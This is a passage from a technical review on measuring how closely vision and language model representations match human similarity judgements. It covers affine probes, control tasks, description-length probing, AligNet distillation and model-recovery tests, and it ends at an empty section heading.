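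For similarity judgements, the equivalent control is to fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights, using its own best λ, and test it on the same new objects. An untrained network's random filters still respond to colour, texture and edges, and a linear map can turn some of this into agreement with people, since plants are mostly green and many tools are grey and elongated. Subtracting the untrained network's probed score from the trained network's shows what training contributed. A probe fitted directly to the pixel values shows how much agreement was available before any network processed the picture.

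In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared only trained networks, so their results don't show how much of the probe's gain depends on training. The probe raises the accuracy of Jigsaw, a network trained only to put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, from 39.6% to 50.1%. That is a gain of 10.6 points, against 13.9 for CLIP ViT-L/14. If an untrained network also reached 50% after a fit, Jigsaw's gain would not be evidence of learned concepts, but if it reached only 38%, most of the gain would be due to training.

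*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for dimensions that recur across many networks and tests how well they predict human triplet choices. Mean accuracy was 43.8% for trained networks and 35.2% for untrained ones, with chance at 33.3%. Because untrained networks scored so close to chance, architecture and pixels are unlikely to account for most of the agreement. But the test used dimensions that networks share, so it doesn't show how far an affine probe with hundreds of thousands of weights could raise the accuracy of a single untrained network. Fitting such a probe to an untrained network would be a more direct control, but published examples are hard to find.

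The comparison must also use the same preprocessing and the same fit for the trained and untrained networks. Earlier analyses of brain scans had found that an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces this result to how those analyses normalised the data before comparing raw similarities. When the researcher instead fitted a ridge regression from the full set of features, the trained network matched V1 better in two separate datasets. An untrained network's raw score is therefore a poor baseline for a trained network's probed score.

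### Random choices and reversed choices

Another way to test the probe is to keep the network and replace the human data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

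| Probe | Task | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| small neural network | part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| bilinear | which word each word depends on | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

The linear probe and the small network are equally accurate on the real task, but the network is far better at memorising. The bilinear probe is the most similar to the affine probe, because it also scores a pair of vectors with a matrix between them. Its low selectivity shows that a linear form alone doesn't prevent memorising. Limiting the matrix to few dimensions, using less training data and penalising large weights could all make probes more selective, although finding the right setting took some searching.

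For the triplets, a control task could shuffle the VICE vectors among the objects, so that the otter gets the teapot's vector, and simulate choices from the shuffled vectors. The simulated choices should be as noisy as people's, as in Avitan and Golan's simulations. If the researcher splits the triplets at random, this control measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe's accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share of the rest it guesses correctly. With an object-level split, no test object occurs in training, so the probe can only guess and the control measures little.

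A shuffle within categories would be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had learned more than position. For objects, the vectors would be shuffled within each category. If the otter swaps vectors with the camel and the teapot with the saucepan, the simulated choices still separate animals from kitchenware but lose the finer distinctions. A probe fitted to human choices should predict new human choices better than one fitted to the simulated choices,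 unless it has learned only the broad categories.

Control tasks have drawn criticism, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents them as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that a high control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, since vectors that identify each word clearly make random tags easier to memorise.

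In their control experiment for the gLocal transform, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human choice with one of the two rejected objects. These "human-adversarial" labels reverse the order of human preferences, so they are not noise. If people choose three objects with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the adversarial labels fall on them with probabilities 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45.

The probe can't learn that reversal, because M cannot give any direction a negative weight. Its next best option is to shrink W towards a small multiple of the identity, which brings all three probabilities closer to a third without changing the cosines. This may be why the adversarial fit sometimes left the representation unchanged. The experiment measured performance on other tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in odd-one-out accuracy an uninformative fit could produce.

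To run a random-label control, a researcher would draw each training label at random from the three objects, refit the map, and test it on real human choices. With the scaled-identity penalty, the expected score is roughly the zero-shot score, so any improvement would suggest a leak between the two sets of objects or a correction that needs no human data. With the Frobenius penalty, the score may be lower than that.

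### Description length and learning curves

Accuracy alone doesn't show how difficult it was for the probe to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the labels from a sender who knows them all to a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a model. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They refit the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block. If the representation makes the labels easy to learn, the predictions become good early and the whole message is short.

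Voita and Titov call this the online code. They also compute a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the labels. The table gives ELMo's variational code lengths for real part-of-speech tags and for Hewitt and Liang's random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
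| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needs far more bits to learn the random tags. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, while the code lengths differ by a factor of more than five. The online code gives similar results, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones at layer 1.

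Disagreement between people would make the differences much smaller for triplets. Random guessing gives a loss of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per choice. When people's choices split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, even a model that predicts those shares exactly has an average loss of 1.30 bits, only 18% lower. A useful report would therefore compare how much a probe and VICE each reduce the loss relative to guessing on the same choices.

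The blocks would also have to introduce new objects. If they held only new triplets of familiar objects, memorising would shorten the message, just as it inflates accuracy under a random split. The same applies to a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of data used in the fit. Because a triplet needs all three of its objects, halving the objects leaves an eighth of the triplets, and keeping a tenth of the 1,236 training objects leaves only about 430 triplets. A researcher would therefore need two curves, one made by removing objects and the other by removing judgements while keeping all the objects, both tested on the same unseen objects. A representation that reaches 60% accuracy after a few thousand judgements already has most of the right structure, while the fit supplies more of the structure if several hundred thousand are needed. Selectivity and description length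 still seem to be confined to language research, and work on human similarity judgements still relies mainly on accuracies and correlations.

### What to report with a gain

1. The number of objects and triplets used for fitting, for choosing the settings and for testing, with no object in more than one of the three groups.
2. The zero-shot and probed scores for the same layer and the same test triplets. The 2022 results by Muttenthaler and colleagues pair the better raw score of two layers with the probed score of one, so subtracting them can understate the gain.
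3. The spread of the gain over several random divisions of the objects.
4. The probed score of an untrained network with the same architecture, and of the pixels, each with its own best penalty.
5. The score after a fit to random choices, and after centring or whitening without any fit.
6. Raw and fitted agreement with at least one other human dataset, preferably including judgements within a single category.
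7. Accuracy as a function of the number of objects and, separately, of the number of judgements.

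## What the two scores show across models, layers and concepts

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed both scores on the THINGS triplets for more than 70 networks. The table shows six of these networks in order of zero-shot score. The last column gives the gain divided by the distance from the zero-shot score to the noise ceiling of 67.22%.

| Network | What it learned to do | Zero-shot | Probed | Gain (points) | Share of the gap closed |
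|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories | 37.03% | 51.42% | 14.39 | 48% |
| RotNet | tell the angle of a rotated photograph | 39.83% | 50.82% | 10.99 | 40% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | match images with captions | 46.71% | 60.64% | 13.93 | 68% |
| SimCLR | recognise two altered copies of one photograph | 47.28% | 56.37% | 9.09 | 46% |
| AlexNet | sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories | 50.47% | 53.84% | 3.37 | 20% |
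| ViT-G/14 | sort three billion photographs into about 30,000 categories | 53.94% | 61.18% | 7.24 | 55% |

RotNet gains 11 points and ends about where AlexNet starts. ViT-L/16 gains slightly more than CLIP ViT-L/14 but ends nine points below it. ViT-G/14 gains half as much as CLIP and ends slightly higher. A large gain can therefore reflect a low start, so the gain is only informative alongside the final score. The last column corrects for the room each network had to improve, but ViT-L/16 still ranks above SimCLR there, even though SimCLR ends five points higher.

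The two scores rank the networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.774, but there are exceptions. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 has a lower zero-shot score than AlexNet, but after probing it scores higher than every network trained only on ImageNet. When Muttenthaler's group applied the same fitted matrices to the two sets of arranged pictures, the correlation between zero-shot and probed agreement was 0.749 for the 118 natural images and 0.519 for the pictures from 48 categories.

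### Training data and objective matter more than size

Across all the networks, accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly related to how well they agreed with people, with a correlation of 0.10 for the zero-shot score and 0.22 for the probed score. To check whether the triplet format was responsible, Muttenthaler and colleagues made artificial triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, with two images from one broad category and one from another. ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.70 with accuracy on these triplets, so the weak correlations come from the human choices rather than the format.

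Architecture makes little difference to the probed score. Sixteen classifiers of different designs, all trained with the same objective, range from 72% to 81% in ImageNet accuracy, but their probed scores all lie between 55.0% and 56.1%. Depth doesn't help either. In this group, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers have probed scores of 56.05%, 55.95% and 56.04%. ResNets of the same three depths from another source are more accurate on ImageNet but have lower probed scores of 53.72%, 52.06% and 50.74%. Both sets were trained on the same photographs, so details of training alone can lower the probed score by two to five points.

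The effect of the training objective is clearest in models that are otherwise the same. A ResNet-50 trained with the standard classification loss scores 50.89% zero-shot and 55.97% with an affine probe. With cosine softmax, a loss that classifies by angle, the score rises from 52.82% to 56.73%. With an added penalty on large logits, it rises from 47.67% to 54.21%. The probe reduces the spread of the three scores from 5.2 points to 2.5, as we would expect if some losses distort the scale of a representation more than its content. But a version trained to minimise squared error reaches only 49.87% even with a probe, so scale doesn't explain every difference between objectives.

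The self-supervised networks SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to pull copies of the same photograph together and push different photographs apart. They score 47% to 48% zero-shot and about 56% after probing. Barlow Twins and SwAV, also self-supervised, don't use different photographs as negative examples in this way. They do better on ImageNet but score only about 42% zero-shot and 50% to 52% after probing. Probing widens the gap between SimCLR and Barlow Twins from 4.8 points to 5.9, although Muttenthaler's group reports that it reduces the differences among such methods.

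More varied training data usually helps. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 scores 38.31% zero-shot and 50.48% probed when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 44.62% and 56.49% when trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. The small ViT-S/32 improves by a similar amount, but ViT-L/16's probed score is about 51% with either version. All the networks trained on captioned images have probed scores of 60% to 61%, and so does ViT-G/14, which learned from labels, so captions don't seem to be essential. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but the probed scores hardly differed, so Muttenthaler's group doubted that even larger collections would close the gap to VICE's 64%.

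Networks trained on Ecoset are less aligned with people than the same architectures trained on ImageNet, even though Ecoset is about as large and its 565 categories were selected to reflect people's natural surroundings. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* gives Ecoset's smaller number of categories as the most likely reason.

### The best layer before and after a fit

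In classifiers trained with the standard loss, the logits have higher zero-shot scores than the penultimate layer. With a fitted affine probe, the penultimate layer nearly always scores higher. It has this advantage after fitting because the last layer computes the logits as Vx + c, where x is the penultimate representation. A probe on the logits therefore computes W(Vx + c) + b, which is also an affine map of x. Apart from the effects of the penalty, a probe on the penultimate layer can do anything that a probe on the logits can, and it can also use information that V discards.

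V works rather like a probe fitted to category labels instead of human choices. It stretches the directions that separate the categories, which probably explains the logits' advantage before a probe is fitted. The advantage is specific to similarity judgements. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on twelve other datasets, the penultimate layer almost always did better than the logits.

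### Stable Diffusion, block by block

Image generators have many more candidate layers. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it in steps with a network called a U-Net. The U-Net's first blocks reduce the image to coarser and coarser grids (down-sampling), a bottleneck block processes the coarsest, and later blocks enlarge it again (up-sampling). In their study of diffusion models, Linhardt and colleagues added a chosen amount of noise to each THINGS photograph, ran the U-Net once, and averaged each block's activations over all positions in the image. The table gives the scores of each model's best block and of the text encoder that reads prompts for version 2.1.

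| Representation | Zero-shot | Probed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.29% | 54.48% | 11.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, given the object's name | 44.02% | 57.24% | 13.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.31% | 56.29% | 10.98 |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.47% | 55.60% | 10.13 |
| text encoder, object's name only | 48.47% | 57.38% | 8.91 |

The gains are large, but without text none of the three models scores above SimCLR's 56.37%. SimCLR was trained on ImageNet alone, whereas the Stable Diffusion models were trained on a collection of about five billion captioned images. The Stable Diffusion models may not represent the relevant dimensions much better than smaller models do, unless a more flexible map would extract more.

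The second up-sampling block agrees with people best, which was unexpected because studies of other diffusion models had found the most meaning in the bottleneck. In version 1.5, the middle of the network comes close to the best block. Fitting a separate map to each block generally raises the scores but doesn't change the pattern across blocks and noise levels, so the probe doesn't reveal a well-aligned layer that had a low raw score. Noise of up to about 30% lowers agreement only slightly, but from 80% the photograph is barely identifiable and agreement drops. In the first down-sampling block, accuracy can fall below the 33.3% expected from guessing, because ties between pairs count as errors.

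Linhardt's group also predicted the VICE dimensions from each block of version 2.1. Red, green and yellow were easiest to predict from blocks near the input or output, and most other dimensions from the second up-sampling block. At noise levels above 50%, the innermost blocks represented colour increasingly well, perhaps because the model has to determine colours early in generating an image.

A prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the object's name keeps agreement stable even at high noise. In the last two rows of the table, the U-Net given the name reaches a probed score of 57.24%, almost the same as the 57.38% of the text encoder, which never processes the photograph. This suggests that when noise hides the picture, the score mainly reflects what the name conveys. A caption written by another model works about as well as the exact name. People doing the task see only pictures, so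 the scores without text are the fairer comparison.

### Which concepts the fit recovers

A network's overall score can hide large differences between concepts. To score concepts separately, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly. They assigned each triplet to the VICE dimension with the highest combined value for the pair people kept together. A perfect model would get all of these triplets right, so the 67% ceiling doesn't apply.

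Before a probe is fitted, the ranking of the networks changes from concept to concept. For vehicles, the ResNets trained with cosine softmax do best and the image-caption networks are among the worst. For one of the animal dimensions, the image-caption networks do well and the ImageNet networks are worst. The raw representation of ViT-G/14 scores lower than the best ImageNet network on tools, technology, paper and liquids. Yet a regression predicts all 45 dimensions better from ViT-G/14 than from the best ImageNet network. ViT-G/14 therefore does contain the information about tools and paper, and its raw scores are low because of how its representation weights those distinctions.

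With a fitted probe, the image-caption networks and ViT-G/14 score highest on almost every concept, though not on outdoor objects or powdery things. Food and animals are easy to recover from most networks, while sports equipment and royal objects are hard, especially from networks trained on ImageNet. For most networks, regression explains more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices, and less in the minor ones. Minor dimensions decide fewer triplets, so a probe has less data to learn them from. Limited data can't fully explain the poor results on sports equipment and royal objects, because the image-caption networks do far better on them with the same human data.

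Muttenthaler's group also sorted the triplets by how much VICE predicts people would disagree about them. On the clearest triplets, the raw representations of CLIP and ViT-G/14 make almost no errors, while ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised networks get 10% to 30% wrong. CLIP ViT-L/14 still has a lower zero-shot score than AlexNet overall, so its errors apparently come from triplets that people disagree about more.

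### Language models on word triplets

On the word triplets in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the best language models, without any fitting, agree with the majority as often as the average person does. They match 82% of the majority choices, while Linhardt and colleagues report 74% for an older kind of model built from ratings of how people experience each word through their senses and actions.

These percentages are not comparable with those for THINGS. The word task offers two options instead of three, and it scores a model against the majority vote instead of one person's answer. A model could match every majority vote, so the human average is not a noise ceiling. The tasks also differ in difficulty because a word, unlike an image, has no background or lighting. Linhardt's group chose words partly so that people and models would receive the same stimulus.

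As with images, model size matters little. Among the models that had received only their initial training, the best was one of the smallest, OpenELM with 450 million parameters. But the best layer depends on the model family, which was not the case for images. In the OpenELM model with 1.1 billion parameters, agreement rises almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma 2 with 2 billion, it has two separate peaks.

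The models' answers often match human judgments less well than their representations do. When Linhardt's group asked the smallest Qwen-2.5 model the question in words, its answers matched the human majority on 44% of triplets, while cosines from its best layer matched 80%. For the Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, both figures were 79%. Small models can therefore hold information about word meaning that their answers don't show. The representations also share some errors. Most people judge "meow" to be closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" is, but the representations of all the models without instruction training place "rat" closer.

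### AligNet: moving the fitted map into the network

An affine probe leaves the network as it was, so anyone who wants the aligned representation has to apply the map afterwards. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, describes a way to change the network itself. The method, called AligNet, has four steps:

1. Fit an affine map to a teacher, the image-caption network SigLIP-So400m, using the THINGS triplets. The fit uses the scaled-identity penalty and VICE's estimated probabilities as targets. It raises the teacher's accuracy from 44.24% to 61.70%.
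2. Apply the teacher and its map to the ImageNet training photographs and group the results into clusters. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. Turn the teacher's similarities into a probability for each possible odd one out.
4. Adjust all the weights of a second network, the student, until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. A penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones limits the change.

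The teacher makes up for the shortage of human data because it can produce judgments for any number of photographs that no participant has compared. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for six students. CapPa was trained to write captions, DINOv1 and DINOv2 were trained on unlabelled photographs, and ViT-B and ViT-L are ImageNet classifiers. The "unaligned teacher" column gives the results when the researchers left out the affine map in step 1.

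| Student | Original | Affine probe | Unaligned teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.92% | 45.47% | 47.47% | 60.45% |
| ViT-L | 34.84% | 44.40% | 49.30% | 60.75% |
| DINOv1 | 46.75% | 56.80% | 47.91% | 60.56% |
| DINOv2 | 51.24% | 60.51% | 49.49% | 62.13% |
| CapPa | 40.58% | 61.04% | 46.97% | 62.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 61.53% | 46.44% | 62.54% |

After AligNet, all six students score at least 60% without a probe. The human judgements are essential, because students that learn from the unaligned teacher score 50% or less. For SigLIP, CapPa and DINOv2, an affine probe on the original network came within two points of AligNet's result, so fine-tuning mostly builds in structure that an affine map could already extract. For the ImageNet classifiers, AligNet beats the probe by 15 to 16 points, so those networks must have acquired much of their new structure from the teacher.

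A high zero-shot score from an AligNet student shows agreement with humans without a probe, but human choices have shaped the student's weights, so the score can't be evidence that training on photographs alone produces human-like concepts. Anyone comparing zero-shot scores has to check whether each network's training included similarity judgements.

The table may exaggerate the gains for two reasons. The original scores use inner products instead of cosines, which may lower them. Indirect information about the test objects may also have reached the teacher through VICE's probabilities, as it may have reached the regression through VICE's dimensions. But the improvement carries over to data not used in the fit. On the 118 arranged images, the rank correlation for ViT-B rises from 0.056 to 0.225 with the probe and to 0.748 with AligNet.

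The probed scores have barely risen since 2022. SigLIP scores 61.5% to 61.7%, only slightly above the 61.2% of the best networks in the earlier study. This fits the prediction that larger image datasets would not close the gap.

AligNet also improved performance on other tasks. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy increased in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, every student improved, by up to 9.5 points.

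### Broad and fine distinctions

The earlier transfer tests did not show whether a map fitted to THINGS helps with judgements within a single category. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* tests this with ratings that Peterson's group collected. On the set of mixed objects, the affine probe raised the rank correlation of all seven students by 0.11 to 0.33. When objects were compared only within their own category, the change in the average correlation over animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables ranged from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.10. The probe therefore mainly recovers broad distinctions. AligNet did better on finer distinctions, but the improvement was limited to animals and automobiles, which the researchers suspect are more common in THINGS than the other three categories.

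The same researchers collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people who were shown triplets of ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people answered each triplet, and a model scores a point when it matches their most common answer.

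| Network | Coarse: original | Coarse: probe | Coarse: AligNet | Fine: original | Fine: probe | Fine: AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% |

The probe raises every coarse score in the table but lowers three of the four fine ones. DINOv1 has the best fine score before any fitting, and neither method improves it. Most of the original networks already do well on class-boundary triplets because telling categories apart is close to what they learned to do. The four networks here score between 82% and 90% on these triplets.

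On coarse triplets, AligNet students exceed the human score of 61.9%, which is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. Like the human average on the word triplets, this score is not a ceiling, and a model that exceeds it doesn't necessarily judge similarity better than people.

Two of Google's general-purpose models, since superseded, answered the same questions from a prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority on 55.0% of coarse triplets and 58.8% of fine ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3% of each. These scores are about equal to or slightly above those of the better vision networks before alignment. They measure the models' answers, which may differ from what their representations contain, as with the small Qwen model.

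The difference between coarse-grained and fine-grained alignment may matter to people who want to understand a network's features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested how well people could predict where a feature would respond in a new image. Fine-grained alignment was high in all the vision transformers they studied and didn't predict how interpretable the features were. Coarse-grained alignment correlated more strongly with interpretability.

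### Adding a context image

All the scores so far use one fixed similarity for each pair of images. Born and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. They used data in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. From each trial they made six triplets, each combining the two chosen images with one of the six unchosen ones, and treated the central image as context. The fixed model applies an affine probe and then divides the resulting vector by its length. The context model adds a matrix computed from the central image, which changes the weight of each direction from one trial to the next.

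| Network | No fit | Fixed affine map | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The affine map adds 11 points to the original SigLIP but only about 2 to the AligNet version, which suggests that AligNet had already made most of the changes a fixed map can make. Context adds another 7 to 10 points in every row, so some of what looks like a limit of the representation under a fixed map is a limit of the similarity measure. The original ViT, however, stays more than 13 points behind the AligNet version even with context.

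The fitted scores may be somewhat too high, because Born's group divided the data by trial rather than by image, so the same images could appear in both fitting and testing. Building the triplets also assumes that the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the third, although participants were not asked whether they were.

### Ratings of rocks by vision-language models

Researchers can also fit a map to a model's stated judgements when they can't read its activations. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that accept images and text to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar rocks close together. Then they rotated, shifted and rescaled this space to match one derived from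 people. This map is more restricted than the affine probe because it can't mix and stretch the dimensions freely.

Before the fit, the models' average ratings for pairs of rock types correlated strongly with people's. Correlations for single pairs of photographs were modest, but most of those pairs had only one or two human ratings. After the fit, the eight-dimensional space derived from the ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with the human dimensions at 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue. When Sanders and colleagues allowed ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, which shows that the ratings contained information about hue, most of which was missing from the eight-dimensional space.

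The fit and the correlations use the same 360 photographs, so they don't show whether the map would work for new rocks. Sanders's group found support for the result in a separate test, which used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variance in their answers, compared with 83.5% for the space built from human ratings, probably because the human ratings were sparse and noisy. With five more human-rated dimensions and adjustable weights, the difference almost disappeared (92.8% and 92.1%).

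## Whether the best probed score identifies the most human-like model

The best networks are nearly tied on probed score. In the 2022 results, ViT-G/14, which learned from category labels, and CLIP ViT-L/14, which learned from captions, finished about half a point apart. A scientist studying which kind of training leads to human-like vision needs to know whether the higher-scoring network is also the one closer to people. Nobody knows which network is closest to people, so Avitan and Golan used a model in place of the people and checked whether the usual comparison would identify that model.

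### A test with a known answer

The method is called model recovery. With two candidates, A and B, it works like this:

1. Fit a matrix to A so that it predicts human choices as well as possible.
2. Use the fitted A to generate artificial choices for new triplets, with as much randomness as people show.
3. Discard the fitted matrix, and fit both A and B from scratch to some of the artificial choices.
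4. Score both on artificial choices about objects left out of the fit.

A produced the choices, so A should win. If B wins, the same comparison on human data could also favour the wrong model.

The dog, the cat and the toaster show how B can score higher than A. Let A be the network from the earlier examples, with the dog at (3, 1), the cat at (−3, 1) and the toaster at (3, −1). B holds the same information but emphasizes the second coordinate instead of the first, with the dog at (1, 3), the cat at (−1, 3) and the toaster at (1, −3). Once fitted to people, A makes the toaster the odd one out. B's raw inner products already give that answer with near certainty, while A has to learn it again from a limited number of noisy choices, with a penalty for moving away from its original geometry. With unlimited data and no penalty, the two would score the same, because a linear map turns either representation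 into the other. With limited data, B may well predict the fitted A's choices better than A does.

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) had already run a similar test for models of the brain. It replaced brain recordings with the activations of a known network and checked whether a network of the same architecture, trained from a different random start, would predict them best. For several layers, linear regression favoured the wrong architecture. In one case the regression matched ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to CORnet-S, which has them, so a neuroscientist would have inferred feedback that wasn't there. These data contained no noise, whereas human choices are very noisy and Avitan and Golan's simulations include that noise.

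### Recovery with 20 networks

Avitan and Golan used 20 vision networks, including classifiers, self-supervised networks and networks trained on captioned images. They fitted a full matrix to each network using 4.5 million THINGS choices and the scaled-identity penalty. They then calibrated each model to the level of human disagreement, so all the models produced equally noisy data, however well they predicted people's choices.

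For each amount of data, the researchers ran 600 simulations by drawing 30 random sets of triplets and having each of the 20 models answer every set. They then tested which of the 20 models best predicted the answers in each simulation, fitting a new matrix for each model and using its own best penalty strength. A random guess at which model had produced the answers would be right 5% of the time.

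With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the model that had generated the answers had the best probed score less than 20% of the time. With about 100,000, it did so less than half the time. The rate then levelled off and stayed below 80% even with 4.2 million triplets. A real experiment with THINGS would have fewer triplets than that, because splitting the objects into three parts leaves only about 1.3 million of the 4.5 million choices for fitting.

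Recovery did not improve when W was made the same size for every network. The networks had between 512 and 4,096 units, so W had between about 262,000 and 16.8 million entries, and the larger matrices could fit any data better. To test whether this affected recovery, Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with only the first 500 principal components of each network, which gave every W 250,000 entries.

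They also added ten more networks, mostly trained on images and text, and recovery then levelled off near 70%. The winner had the right type of training objective (supervised, self-supervised or image-text) in 73.7% of simulations, only slightly more often than it was the right network, which suggests that most of the errors were not mix-ups between networks trained in similar ways. The winner had the right architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) 70.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

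### Which networks win and lose

CLIP RN50 often got the best score on answers that another network had generated. Removing it wouldn't solve the problem, because four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data, so more than one other network typically scored higher.

To find out why, Avitan and Golan examined how the generating model's lead over each rival related to properties of both networks, using 11,400 comparisons from the largest simulations. One property was the shift, which measures how much the fit to human choices had changed the distances between images. Rivals with a large shift tended to do badly on other networks' data (standardised coefficient 0.495). Generating models with a large shift tended to do badly on their own data, though this effect was about half as strong. Generating models also did worse if many dimensions still carried meaningful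 variance after the fit (−0.455).

The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for dimensionality. The 11,400 comparisons come from only 20 networks, so the estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval for dimensionality from −0.84 to −0.18. When the researchers instead measured dimensionality from distances between neighbouring images, it no longer had a significant effect, while the shift still did. The two-network example above shows how a large shift could cause a network to lose, but a regression over 20 networks can't establish the cause.

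The table gives accuracies on the human choices for 11 of the networks and the average for all 20. The thin map in these results has 30 outputs.

| Network | No fit | Diagonal | Thin | Full | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 0.21 |
| DeiT3 | 46.5% | 52.0% | 58.1% | 57.9% | 0.38 |
| SimCLR (ViT-L) | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0.48 |
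| DINOv2 | 41.3% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 0.54 |
| VGG19 | 46.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 0.39 |
| ConvNeXt | 44.9% | 47.5% | 53.7% | 53.5% | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet B7 | 40.9% | 46.0% | 52.8% | 52.5% | 0.55 |
| NASNet | 38.0% | 43.4% | 51.6% | 51.1% | 0.52 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 51.2% | 50.7% | 0.62 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 0.44 |

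The last three networks often scored below another network on their own data, and all three have large shifts. CLIP RN50, which has the smallest shift, also did well on answers from networks that work quite differently, so its first place on the human data is weak evidence that people's representations resemble CLIP's in particular.

A small shift could itself count as a form of human-likeness. The fit had to change CLIP RN50 less than the other networks, and its original geometry was already comparatively close to that of VICE. The probed score measures only alignment after the fit, so a researcher who cares about how much the fit changed a network should report the shift as well.

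### Accuracy and identifiability

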